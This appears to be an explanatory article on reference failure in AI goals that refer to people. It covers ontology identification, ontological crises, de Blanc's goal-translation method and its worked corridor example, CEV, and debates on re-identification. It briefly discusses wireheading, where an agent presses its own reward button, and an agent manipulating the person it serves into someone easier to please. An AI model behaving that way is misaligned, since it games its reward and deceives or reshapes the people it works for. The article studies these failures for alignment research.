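# Reference failure in AI goals that point at people or their deliberation

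## What a goal that refers to people has to find in the world

Reference failure occurs when an AI's goal mentions people but its *pointer*, the part that should pick out those people or their thinking, picks out nothing, several things, or the wrong thing. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the ends their designers intend. Designers can rarely list every outcome they want, so some propose an *indirect goal*, which refers to what people value, what they would approve, or what they would conclude after long thought, instead of naming an outcome. Pablo's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of a goal that refers to "what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions".

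A goal that refers to people or their deliberation is attractive because nobody has to know the right answer in advance. But the agent has to find particular people in its own representation of the world, and it may have learned that representation in a way that didn't specify where people would appear.

Suppose Ada has inherited an orchard, and an AI agent has the goal of bringing about whatever she would approve after a week's reflection. The agent can sell the land, lease it or replant it. Ada has never said which she prefers, and she isn't sure herself.

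### The agent's model and the goal defined on it

The agent uses a *world model*, a representation from which it predicts what its actions will bring about. The *ontology* of that model is the kinds of things and states it contains: trees, contracts, bank balances, people. (Philosophers also use "ontology" for the study of what exists. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, separates that sense from the computer scientist's, which is the one that matters here.)

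Very little of this reaches the agent directly. It receives camera images, messages and bank records, and it infers the rest. A quantity that a model infers and never observes is a *latent variable*. Ada's reluctance to part with her father's trees is an obvious example, but physical things can be latent variables too. Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that trees, cars and even atoms are latent variables for a human being, whose raw data are closer to photon counts in the eye. Ada herself is a latent variable for the agent, which posits her to explain the pixels and text it receives.

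A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent should prefer. The agent then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*)

The sum runs over the states *s* in the agent's ontology, and the probabilities P come from the world model. De Blanc (2011) concludes in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that a programmer who writes U by hand has to understand the states it ranges over. That is easy enough if the programmer designed the ontology, but it may be impossible if the agent learned it from experience.

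For Ada, U(*s*) should be 1 if she would approve *s* after a week's reflection and 0 if she wouldn't. Written out, with M for the world model:

U(*s*) = approve(reflect(ada(M)), *s*)

So the agent needs a part of the model that stands for Ada, a way to work out how that part would change over a week of reflection, and a way to tell from the result whether she approves. The sensors don't label any of these. Ada may also spend the week at work and never think about the orchard, in which case the agent is looking for the result of reflection that never took place.

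The *referent* of a term or variable is the thing it stands for, in the world or in another model. For a goal to refer to a woman named Ada, the word "Ada" in the goal must attach to the right variable in the model, and that variable must stand for her. Even if the model represents her very well, the goal may be attached to some other variable.

Good prediction doesn't guarantee the link between word and variable. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* illustrates this with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable program that might be generating its inputs. Designers who wanted AIXI to produce diamonds would get stuck, because there is no general rule for getting a count of diamonds from the internal workings of an arbitrary program that predicts a webcam feed well. There is no such rule for Ada either, and she is much harder to define than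 a carbon lattice. If the agent later replaces its model with a better one, it may also face an *ontological crisis*, in which its goal is no longer well defined in the new ontology.

### Five things the goal could aim at

As worded, the goal is to adopt the conclusion of a *deliberation*, a process of reflection by real or hypothetical people. Its designer could have chosen a more readily available target.

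| Target | What the agent must locate in its model | What speaks for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A signal Ada sends, such as a button press | Only the input channel on which the signal arrives | The channel stays the same when the model changes, so the agent never has to find it again |
| Her answers to questions | Ada as the speaker, the meaning of her words, and the difference between her reply and one that somebody else produced | She can talk about things no sensor measures, and she can correct a mistake |
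| Her brain as a physical system | One particular body of matter, with its boundaries and a date | It has a position and a causal history, and finding it takes no theory of what she wants |
| Her values | The variables in Ada's own picture of the world that she cares about, and how she weighs them | They cover things she will never see and questions nobody will ask her |
| The conclusion of her deliberation | Ada at a starting point, a procedure for reflection, and the output of that procedure | It allows for her ignorance and her errors, including errors about her own values |

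The signal is the easiest to find, but it makes a poor goal. De Blanc grants that a utility function defined purely on the agent's inputs escapes ontological crises, because the set of possible inputs doesn't change. He rejects it anyway because builders care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those. An agent that maximises presses of Ada's button has a reason to press it itself. This is *wireheading*, which Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe as an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. They propose an agent that instead uses the signal as evidence to learn a utility function, under a constraint on its actions that removes that incentive.

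A more general way to avoid wireheading is to define utility on the agent's world model instead of on any input. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard reports examples of such agents that do not choose to deceive themselves. He compares this with his own refusal to become a drug addict, which he explains by saying that his model of the world predicts he would stop valuing his health and his wife. The approach looks right, but an agent whose utility depends on Ada instead of a signal has to find Ada, so designers who adopt it take on the problem of reference failure.

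Answers carry more information than button presses, but they only reflect what Ada notices. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The pictures barely show a distant genocide, the person misses it, and the AI learns at best that people prefer not to see news of genocide. Ada could likewise approve a lease from a two-page summary that leaves out the felling of the oldest trees. A better model of how she judges summaries wouldn't help. Demski argues in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) that even a perfect model of human evaluation would favour options that look good, since people can only look at a small part of what they care about.

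Having an agent ask its programmers when it is in doubt about its goal doesn't remove the problem of reference either. According to LessWrong, "programmer" is then one more term that has to bind to something in the model.

Of the entries in the table, the brain is comparatively easy to identify but almost useless as a final target. If the goal is a brain state of approval, the agent can produce that state with electrodes, much like the AI in Nick Bostrom's example, discussed by Pärnpuu, that makes people happy by stimulating their brains. The brain works better as a starting point for specifying something else. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes using a complete readout of a person's brain state, or an approximate model of the mind, as the input to a further process that works out what the person would want. All the difficulty lies in that further process, which Yudkowsky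 calls "something complicated".

Ada's values are closer to what a helper should serve. She may care that her tenants' children do well, though she will never meet them and nothing she does will show that she cares. But her values are about latent variables in *her* model, and the *pointers problem* is the question of whether those variables correspond to anything in the agent's model or in the world.

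The case for deliberation starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Yudkowsky describes a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, because in a sense he wanted box B all along. *Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), the best-known goal of this kind, extends the idea to everyone. It would have an AI act on what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together, and were more the people we wish we were. The AI would give weight only to the wishes on which the extrapolated people strongly agree.

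Ada's week is a very modest extrapolation. Yudkowsky measures the *distance* of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. After only a week, Ada would probably recognise her own conclusion, but she could not check the result of centuries of extrapolated growth in this way.

### Ways for the pointer to miss

The pointer may have *no referent*. Suppose the orchard belongs to a family firm that has signed its letters "Ada" since the founder died. The agent won't find Ada however long it searches its model. Pärnpuu's example is a system with the goal of locating his sister, when he has no sister. Even if Ada is alive, her deliberation may not produce an answer. Yudkowsky uses *muddle* for self-contradictory wants, such as those of a person who wouldn't want a banana if given one but would complain if not given one. If Ada would regret either selling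 the orchard or keeping it, there may be no option that she would approve.

A phrase in the goal may have *several referents*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) takes an example from Sam Cumming, about a gentleman in Hertfordshire who goes by the name "Ernest" and has got engaged to two women. If two gentlemen fit that description, it doesn't single out either. The agent would have the same problem if a mother and daughter were both called Ada and both on the deed, or if its model represented Ada once as a customer record and once as a body in a kitchen, with no link between them. Ada's reflection can also lead to different decisions. After a week alone in the orchard she might decide to keep it, and after a week with her indebted brother she might decide to sell. Yudkowsky calls this *spread*, and the goal as worded doesn't settle which week counts.

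A goal may also have *the wrong referent*. Suppose Ada's niece answers Ada's messages, and the agent takes "Ada" to mean whoever writes from the account. The agent then serves the niece. A goal that refers to a person's deliberation can go wrong in the same way, because calling a process "volition-extrapolating" doesn't make its output that person's own. Yudkowsky remarks that one could apply the label to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

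Settling on the wrong referent, such as the niece, seems the worst of these outcomes, because everything fits and the agent has no sign of trouble. If a search returns nobody, or two people, a carefully designed agent can at least react to that.

Some cases are hard to classify. According to LessWrong's essay, a diamond-making agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same kinds of bonds but weighs more. The essay compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, because we could know all the facts about its brain and still have to decide how much to care about it. Ada after a severe stroke is a similar case. Whether the pointer has still found her or has found someone else depends partly on what about her the goal was supposed to respect, so learning more about her brain won't settle it.

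### Finding the right person and misjudging her

An agent can also find the right Ada and be wrong about what she wants. It has read her complaints about pruning and predicts that she would sell, but she grumbles about everything she loves. This error calls for different remedies than a failure of reference does. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the underlying task the value generalization problem. People care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

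One established response is to keep the uncertainty explicit. *Value learners & wireheading* describes Daniel Dewey's 2011 design for an agent that holds a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it as it acts and observes. If a drone with this design is unsure whether someone wants a sandwich at home or at work, it can look for evidence. The agent in the orchard can do the same, provided it is watching Ada. If it is watching the niece, each new observation makes it more accurate about the niece but also more confident in the wrong plan.

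That gives a rough test. If better evidence about the thing the agent has found would fix the error, the error wasn't one of reference. But an error that better evidence wouldn't fix may not be one of reference either. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that behaviour alone never determines a person's values, even with a preference for simple explanations, and that a learner can end up with a utility function with the opposite sign. An agent could therefore identify the right woman, have unlimited footage of her, and still infer the opposite of her values.

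Demski separates out a further problem, manipulation. An agent can identify Ada correctly and then change her into someone easier to please.

### Descriptions and causes

Philosophers of language disagree about how a name gets its referent, and a designer can borrow from both of the main answers. *Descriptivism*, the view of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, holds that a speaker associates a description with a name, and the name refers to whatever uniquely fits it. Saul Kripke objected that people can refer to someone even when their description is false or too general to single out the person. Someone who knows only that Einstein was a physicist has a description that fits thousands of people, and someone who believes that Einstein invented the atomic bomb has one that fits Oppenheimer. Both still refer to Einstein. On the *causal* account that Kripke sketched, a name starts with a dubbing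 and then passes from speaker to speaker, each intending to refer to whatever the last one did. Hilary Putnam made a related argument about words for natural kinds, such as "water".

These theories explain how words come to refer, but a designer can choose how a goal refers. LessWrong's essay lists both descriptive and causal candidates for the diamond-maker, which could look for "things that are bound to four similar things" or for "the causes of pictures of diamonds". For Ada, the descriptive pointer could be "the sixty-year-old woman who owns this orchard", and the causal one "whoever gave the instruction in this recording". Kripke's objections to descriptions apply almost unchanged, since a description with too little detail fits several people and a false one picks out the wrong person. The problem is worse for an agent, because a human speaker with a false description can fall back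 on a community that uses the name correctly, and an agent has that fallback only if somebody builds it in.

The causal pointer can still refer to Ada when the agent has false beliefs about her, but every mistake along the causal chain affects it. In an example from Gareth Evans, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a nurse accidentally switches two newborns after their mothers have named them. The man everyone later calls Jack has the name only because a woman gave it to another baby, yet "Jack" plainly refers to him. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, handles such cases by grounding a name in its bearer through many perceptual encounters after the dubbing. For an agent, many encounters with Ada would make one forged letter harmless. But the same mechanism lets reference drift, and if the niece handles the correspondence for long enough, "Ada" comes to mean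 the niece.

Evans preferred a hybrid theory, on which a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. If the niece wrote most of the file, "Ada" may not refer to Ada on this theory either.

A causal pointer also needs some description. A recording of Ada's voice has many causes, including a microphone, a larynx, a woman, and perhaps the lawyer who drafted what she read aloud. Devitt calls the corresponding difficulty for names the *qua problem*. Whoever fixes the reference must already think of the thing as a thing of some kind, so the designer has to write "the *person* who caused this recording", and the agent's model then has to contain persons.

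## Translating the goal into a new world model

Suppose the designer has succeeded, so the agent's model contains persons, one of them is Ada, and the utility function U refers to her. The agent then makes observations that don't fit its model, and it switches to a better one. U assigns numbers only to the states of the old model. Until the new model's states have utilities too, the agent can't compare selling the orchard with leasing it.

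One option is to leave the goal in the ontology the designer wrote it in. A thought experiment about diamonds shows how badly this can fail.

### An agent that keeps its old ontology

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. He picked diamond because it has a short definition (carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms), so nobody can blame a failure on the complexity of human values. In the easiest version, the agent runs on a computer sealed off from the rest of the universe and never has to reason about itself or other clever agents. Yudkowsky thinks the main remaining difficulty is then finding the diamond in the agent's representation of the world.

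Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through one attempt, an agent called AIXI-atomic. Unlike ordinary AIXI, it considers only simulated universes of classical atoms, because its imaginary programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. They represent each atom by a number for its element (6 for carbon), followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s. Every hypothesis uses this format, so the utility function can be applied to all of them.

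The agent gives each atomic universe a prior probability and uses a fixed rule to turn simulated light into predicted webcam pixels. It updates on the pixels it receives and takes the action with the highest expected amount of diamond.

The real universe is quantum mechanical, so none of these hypotheses describes it directly. Once the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest atomic hypothesis that fits them is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the output to the webcam. AIXI-atomic therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe that would contain this computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what behaviour that implies. But the carbon in our universe doesn't count towards its goal, because under the agent's hypothesis that carbon is only simulated data.

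Letting the agent believe in quantum mechanics wouldn't help by itself. Suppose the programmers add quantum universes to the hypothesis space and leave the utility function alone, so that it returns some constant *c* whenever it finds no atoms of the old kind to count. If ε is the probability that remains on atomic universes, then

EU(*a*) = (1 − ε) · *c* + ε · E[diamond | *a*, atomic universe]

The first term is the same for every action, as long as no action changes ε. So the agent chooses exactly as it would if it were certain of living in an atomic universe, even if ε is one in a billion. Arbital states that assigning zero probability to universes made of quarks produces the same behaviour as assigning them constant utility.

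The same calculation applies to Ada. If the designer wrote the goal for a model in which persons are basic objects, and the agent adopts a model of cells and signals, then nothing the agent believes about the woman in the orchard affects its choices, which depend entirely on the remote chance that persons are basic objects.

Strictly speaking, though, AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis. Its prior and its goal share one ontology, and updating only moves probability among hypotheses that the prior already contains. An agent like this either becomes more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, explains its observations in terms of the old ontology, as AIXI-atomic does. Its utility function stays well defined but no longer refers to what the programmers had in mind. Only an agent that can replace its ontology can have a crisis. Such an agent avoids positing the giant atomic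 computer, but it has no usable goal until somebody translates the old one into the new ontology.

Another complaint, from a commenter on Arbital's page, is that the diamond example is so easy that it tempts people to specify a model of the world by hand, which nobody would do in a real case. On this view, whatever procedure taught the agent what a "programmer" is can teach it again under the new physics. This is re-identification, the alternative to translation, which the next section covers. The commenter concedes that getting agents to care about things in the world seems to be a real problem.

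The problem can also arise without a revolution in physics. Arbital predicts that an agent will find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers what underlies them, and a goal attached to the old encoding would fail then too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that an agent smaller than its world has to use several models at different levels of detail, which don't match perfectly and may contradict each other. Such an agent has to translate between models all the time.

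### De Blanc's map from new states to old ones

*Rebinding* a goal means attaching its old terms to things in the new model. Arbital's page says there is no candidate formula for this. That seems too strong, since de Blanc had published one in 2011, though only for small models of a particular kind.

De Blanc's agent starts with an ontology O₀ that its programmers understand and for which they have written U. It then comes to believe that another ontology, O₁, is more accurate. In his example from physics, the agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. A quantum ontology may not include atoms. Ideally, the programmers would translate U into a whole family of ontologies before switching the agent on, but de Blanc works with just two.

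Both are *finite state models*. At each time step the agent outputs a motor symbol, such as "left". The model moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend on the motor symbol and the previous state, and then emits a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. Each motor symbol *x* has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose columns give the probabilities of the next state from each current state. The columns of another matrix, A, give the probabilities of the sensor symbols in each state. Both ontologies use the same motor and sensor symbols, and the whole method depends on these symbols because they are the only things the two models certainly have in common.

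To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a function φ that runs from the new states to the old. This may look backwards, but the agent has a new state in hand and wants a number for it. φ supplies the old state that it most resembles, and U supplies the number. The composed function U∘φ is then a utility function on the new ontology. A new state may resemble several old ones, so φ returns a probability distribution over old states, and the value of a new state *s*₁ is an average:

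(U∘φ)(*s*₁) = Σ φ(*s*₀ | *s*₁) · U(*s*₀)

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical up to relabelling, φ should be that relabelling, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to one. He argues that the near-isomorphic case is relevant because both ontologies model the same reality, so they should resemble it and hence each other. This assumes that models with similar predictions have similar structures. AIXI-atomic is a counterexample of sorts, since its giant computer and the quantum universe predict the same pixels but have very different structures.

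To make "nearly" precise, he adds a function in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. He then borrows *bisimulation* from computer science, which requires that each model be able to simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old ontology with φ, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹ should give an answer close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also give matching sensor readings.

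*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how close they are. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q it is Σ P · ln(P/Q), which is zero when the two are equal and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. Writing D for the sum of these divergences over the columns of two matrices, the method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

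The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ where the one above has A₀φ, and φA₁φ⁻¹ where the one above has A₁φ⁻¹. The printed products are undefined, because A₀φ gives probabilities of sensor symbols while φ⁻¹ takes states as its input. De Blanc writes that A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀, so he intended the version above.

In the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader complained that the paper never justifies its choice of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric, though the paper does specify that the models' own matrices count as the truth. Another thought that upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for an algorithm was highly premature.

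### The corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tests the criterion on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

These are the matrices for the old corridor, with L and R for the two actions:

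```
T₀ᴸ            T₀ᴿ            A₀
1 1 0 0        0 0 0 0        1 0 0 0
0 0 1 0        1 0 0 0        0 1 1 0
0 0 0 1        0 1 0 0        0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0        0 0 1 1
```

And for the new one:

```
T₁ᴸ            T₁ᴿ            A₁
1 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      1 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 0 0      1 0 0 0 0      0 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 1 0      0 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 1      0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 1 1
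```

De Blanc searched for φ and φ⁻¹ by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search got stuck in several local optima, and the best result of ten runs was this:

```
φ (4 × 5)                φ⁻¹ (5 × 4)
1  0  0      0  0        1  0.014  0.001  0
0  1  0.503  0  0        0  0.715  0      0
0  0  0.496  1  0        0  0.270  0.283  0
0  0  0      0  1        0  0      0.715  0
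                         0  0      0      1
```

Each column of φ corresponds to a new cell. The new end cells map to the old end cells, the new second cell maps to the old second, and the new fourth maps to the old third. The new middle cell is split almost evenly between the two old interior cells. If the old right end has utility 1 and the other old cells have utility 0, U∘φ gives 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other new cell, as most people would expect.

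The fit is worse in the interior than at the ends. Suppose the agent steps right from the new second cell. φ takes that cell to the old second cell, a step right in the old model leads to the old third cell, and φ⁻¹ sends this to the new fourth cell with probability 0.715 and to the new middle cell, the correct answer, with probability only 0.283. This prediction adds −ln 0.283, or about 1.26, to the total that the search is minimising. No φ⁻¹ would get every such step right, because each old interior cell has to represent more than one new cell.

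De Blanc observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to an identity matrix, so mapping from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is a fair description of φφ⁻¹. The printed matrix has an odd entry of 0.137 in the first row and third column, but multiplying the two matrices gives 0.001 there, and 0.137 would make the column add up to 1.136 instead of 1. The description fits φ⁻¹φ less well, because the new middle cell maps back to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to map to the second cell (0.360) or the fourth (0.355).

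### A goal in the middle of the corridor

The right end is an easy target, since the agent has a sensor reading that occurs nowhere else. Suppose that its goal had been to stand in the *second* cell. Multiplying the utilities (0, 1, 0, 0) by φ gives

U∘φ = (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0)

The agent still prefers the second cell if it can get there, but the middle cell now has about half the second cell's value. The agent would rather stand in the middle cell for certain than accept a fair coin toss between the second cell and nothing, because the middle cell's value is 0.503 and the toss's expected value is 0.5.

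The number is weakly supported. The corridor is symmetrical, so swapping left and right throughout the printed solution gives another solution with exactly the same score. In that second solution, the middle cell is worth 0.496, and the agent prefers the coin toss.

None of this matters much for a corridor. But suppose the old model had one state in which Ada approves and another in which only a stranger does, and the new model contains a woman with advanced dementia whose behaviour falls about midway between the two. She was once Ada, and φ assigns a value of 0.503 to her approval.

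There are at least two ways to read this. It could be a probability, so that there is a fact about whether this woman is the person the goal meant, and the agent is unsure of it. Then the agent ought to investigate. But φ comes from comparing the two models, and once it has been computed, no observation of the woman changes it. The agent has no reason to look into the matter, and will just go on acting on the average. Or the number could be a degree, so that about half of what mattered about Ada is still there and her approval deserves half the weight. Some people might accept that, but it is a moral claim, and nobody put it into the criterion. ("Deciding what to do when nothing fits, or too much does" takes up the value judgements hidden in rebinding.)

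The hill-climbing found a compromise between incompatible predictions about steps to the left and right, which I don't think either reading describes correctly.

### Two women with the same structure

The split is at least visible in the numbers. Suppose instead that the new model contains Ada and an exact functional duplicate of her. The agent can stand in front of either woman. The action "serve" does what the woman in front of it has asked for, and "walk" takes the agent to the other. Its sensors report whether the woman in front of it is satisfied. The old model had only one woman, and U was 1 when she was satisfied.

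Let P be the matrix that exchanges the two women in every state of the new model. By assumption the exchange changes nothing about how the model works, so PT₁ˣP = T₁ˣ for each action, and A₁P = A₁. Now take any pair φ and φ⁻¹, and replace them by φP and Pφ⁻¹. This is the same translation with the women swapped. Going through the criterion term by term:

- φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ becomes Pφ⁻¹T₀ˣφP. The matrix on the other side, T₁ˣ, equals PT₁ˣP. Both have had their rows and columns rearranged in the same way, so the divergence is the same.
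- A₀φ becomes A₀φP, and A₁ equals A₁P. The same pairs of columns appear in a different order.
- φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ becomes φPT₁ˣPφ⁻¹, which equals φT₁ˣφ⁻¹.
- A₁φ⁻¹ becomes A₁Pφ⁻¹, which equals A₁φ⁻¹.

So the total doesn't change. If the best translation counts only Ada's satisfaction, an equally good one counts only the duplicate's. With that second translation, the agent leaves Ada to serve the duplicate. The search's random starting point determines which translation it finds.

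Labeling one of the women "Ada" wouldn't help, since de Blanc requires that labels make no difference. That requirement is sensible for a method that has to work on models whose labels nobody can read, but it means the method can only find whoever plays a certain role. If both models also recorded who gave the agent its instructions, φ could match that person across them, and the designer would again be relying on a causal pointer.

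Exact duplicates are rare, but inexact ones may be worse. The criterion favors whatever best matches the old model, and the old model of Ada was crude. Once the new model describes Ada in full, a chatbot trained on her letters could match the old model better than she does. The translation would then map the goal to the chatbot instead of producing a tie.

### What the method leaves open

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says he wants to open the subject rather than settle it. The method isn't tractable for large ontologies, because a model with just 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, so a φ between two models of that size has about 10¹⁸ entries. He also leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and the replacement of sensors or motors. The last of these seems the most serious for a working agent, because a new camera removes part of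 the only thing the two models have in common.

He also says that the method separates uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. He thinks it might be better to have one model with utilities for only some of its states and let the agent generalise to the rest. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

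Two more limits follow from the definition of U∘φ. Every column of φ must add up to 1, so φ matches every new state to at least one old state, and the method can't indicate that Ada is missing from the new model. A very poor score could serve as a warning, but de Blanc doesn't set a threshold. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which matches a specification such as "John Smith" against the learned model, does allow that the specification may match no variable. U∘φ also averages old utilities, so its value can't exceed the highest of them. If the new model reveals a use for the orchard that Ada would like far better than anything the old model could represent, U∘φ still can't rank it above the best old option.

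### Goals that would not need translating

Some later proposals try to define utility on something that doesn't change when the agent's model of physics does. Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) objects to defining it on complete physical descriptions of the universe. It instead uses the *Jeffrey–Bolker* framework, in which utilities belong to events, and an event can be anything the agent can think about. "Ada approves of the lease" can have its own value without anyone deriving it from atoms. The values only have to be coherent, meaning that an event's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of the cases it divides into. An agent that discovers quarks keeps its existing events and gains new ways to divide them.

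A review posted below the essay agrees that the ontology problem is real but finds only "some hint of a solution" in the essay. It asks what language the agent states its propositions in, and how observations should change the values of those propositions. This criticism seems right to me, because if the agent's new language has no word for Ada, it can't describe the event of her approving.

The reviewer prefers *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a formal theory in which utility depends on which computations the universe runs. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, presents the original version. Each hypothesis combines beliefs about computations with beliefs about physical states, and different hypotheses can use different physical ontologies. The *bridge transform* determines which computations a given physical universe runs. If an agent switches from modelling the world as atoms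 to modelling it as quantum fields, it works out which computations are running in a new way, but its utility function takes the same inputs as before.

The definition of "runs" uses a set of imaginary answer sheets, each giving a result for every computation of interest. It keeps only the sheets that are consistent with the history of the physical universe. If all the remaining sheets give the same result for 7 × 9, the universe has computed 7 × 9. If some give 16 and others give 42, nothing in the universe depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out.

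The original bridge transform always left open the possibility that every computation was running, so an agent with the goal that Ada should not suffer could never rule out that she was suffering somewhere. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a post from April 2025, introduces a new transform that removes this restriction. According to the post, it also doesn't matter whether a person runs on a brain or on a supercomputer. In the case of the duplicate, the theory therefore treats two exact copies as one computation running twice, though Ada might disagree.

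According to the post, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a connection to learning theory. Nobody has proved how well such an agent would do while still learning about its world. A designer who wants to use the theory for Ada also still has to specify which computation she is.

### Carrying beliefs, rewards and concepts across

Decision theorists have a parallel problem with beliefs. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) discusses *reverse Bayesianism*, a principle from Karni and Vierø (2013). Under this principle, someone who becomes aware of new possibilities keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones. If she thought selling was twice as likely as leasing, she still thinks so after she hears about a third option. The 2019 paper distinguishes *refinement*, which divides the same possibilities more finely, from *expansion*, which adds new ones.

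The distinction is useful for goals too. If the new states are subdivisions of an old one, the old utility constrains their average, but it doesn't constrain states that are really new. De Blanc's φ treats both cases alike, and in his corridor it isn't clear which one applies, since the fifth cell could come from splitting an old cell in two or be an extra one.

Some reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, can cope with a growing world model. The agent in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) can discover a variable it didn't know existed. It then discards the data it gathered under its old model, but uses the relative probabilities it learned from that data to construct priors for the larger model. It revises its model of the rewards as well as its model of how the world changes.

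Work on transferring rewards mostly assumes that the goal doesn't need to be translated into a new world model. *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows how an agent can reuse what it learned under several reward functions when it gets a new reward function that combines them, but the states, actions and dynamics stay the same.

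*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with two environments with different states. Each environment has a function that maps its states to abstract ones, and the two sets of abstract states overlap. The reward is a weighted sum of outcomes. The paper gives conditions under which an abstract model built from the first environment is, in a precise sense, optimal for transfer to the second. One condition is that the reward weights are the same in both environments. That may be a reasonable assumption for a robot that has to open doors in two buildings, but in Ada's case it assumes that somebody has already established which outcomes in the new model are the ones she cared about.

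Armstrong's *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020) describes the general case, in which an agent moves from one imperfect model to another. Each model consists of a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) call the resulting problem *model splintering*, in which features or concepts shift as the world changes. For example, "a litre of gas" is enough of a description for the ideal gas law, but it splits into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on once the model distinguishes between gases. They argue that AI alignment needs a way to extend a concept safely from the context that defined it to a more general one. That goal is hard to disagree with, but stating it doesn't yet provide a formula like de Blanc's.

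An AI can also make a translation necessary by changing the world. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems alter what words like "honesty" and "fairness" mean in practice, for example by making it an ethical question whether a person or a machine wrote a text. According to the paper, retraining on new data can correct a shift in how often things occur, but not a change in what the categories mean. I'm not sure the distinction is so sharp, since new data often include people arguing about the categories. But the agent in the orchard could easily face a similar change in meaning. If it starts drafting Ada's letters, "what Ada wrote" no longer means what it meant when the designer put it in the goal.

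A more hopeful result concerns theories rather than goals. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which someone who holds an old theory can be sure that its latent variables can be translated into a new theory, provided the old theory correctly predicted the relevant parts of the world. "Checking which concepts two world models must share" covers those conditions and whether a person could meet them.

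## Finding the same people again after the model changes

A designer can keep the procedure that found Ada in the old model and run it again on the new one, instead of translating the goal. This avoids having to work out which new states correspond to which old ones. In Arbital's article on ontology identification and the comments below it, Yudkowsky and fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagree about how much this helps.

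Yudkowsky argues that an agent designed to ask its programmers when in doubt must first be able to identify them. If it defines programmers in terms of carbon atoms and its new model of the world contains only quantum fields, it can't identify anyone to ask.

Christiano replies that the leading proposals for indirect goals don't tie the word "programmer" to a particular ontology. They define the agent's behaviour in terms of its perceptions, so it can relearn from those what a programmer is. He thinks it more likely that the agent's beliefs about what the word refers to will change along with its beliefs about physics. Six months later he still considered this reply a serious objection, and said the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have arrived at it independently. He added that the people he had talked to at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, gave a subtler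 justification when pressed. He knew of no public write-up of that justification.

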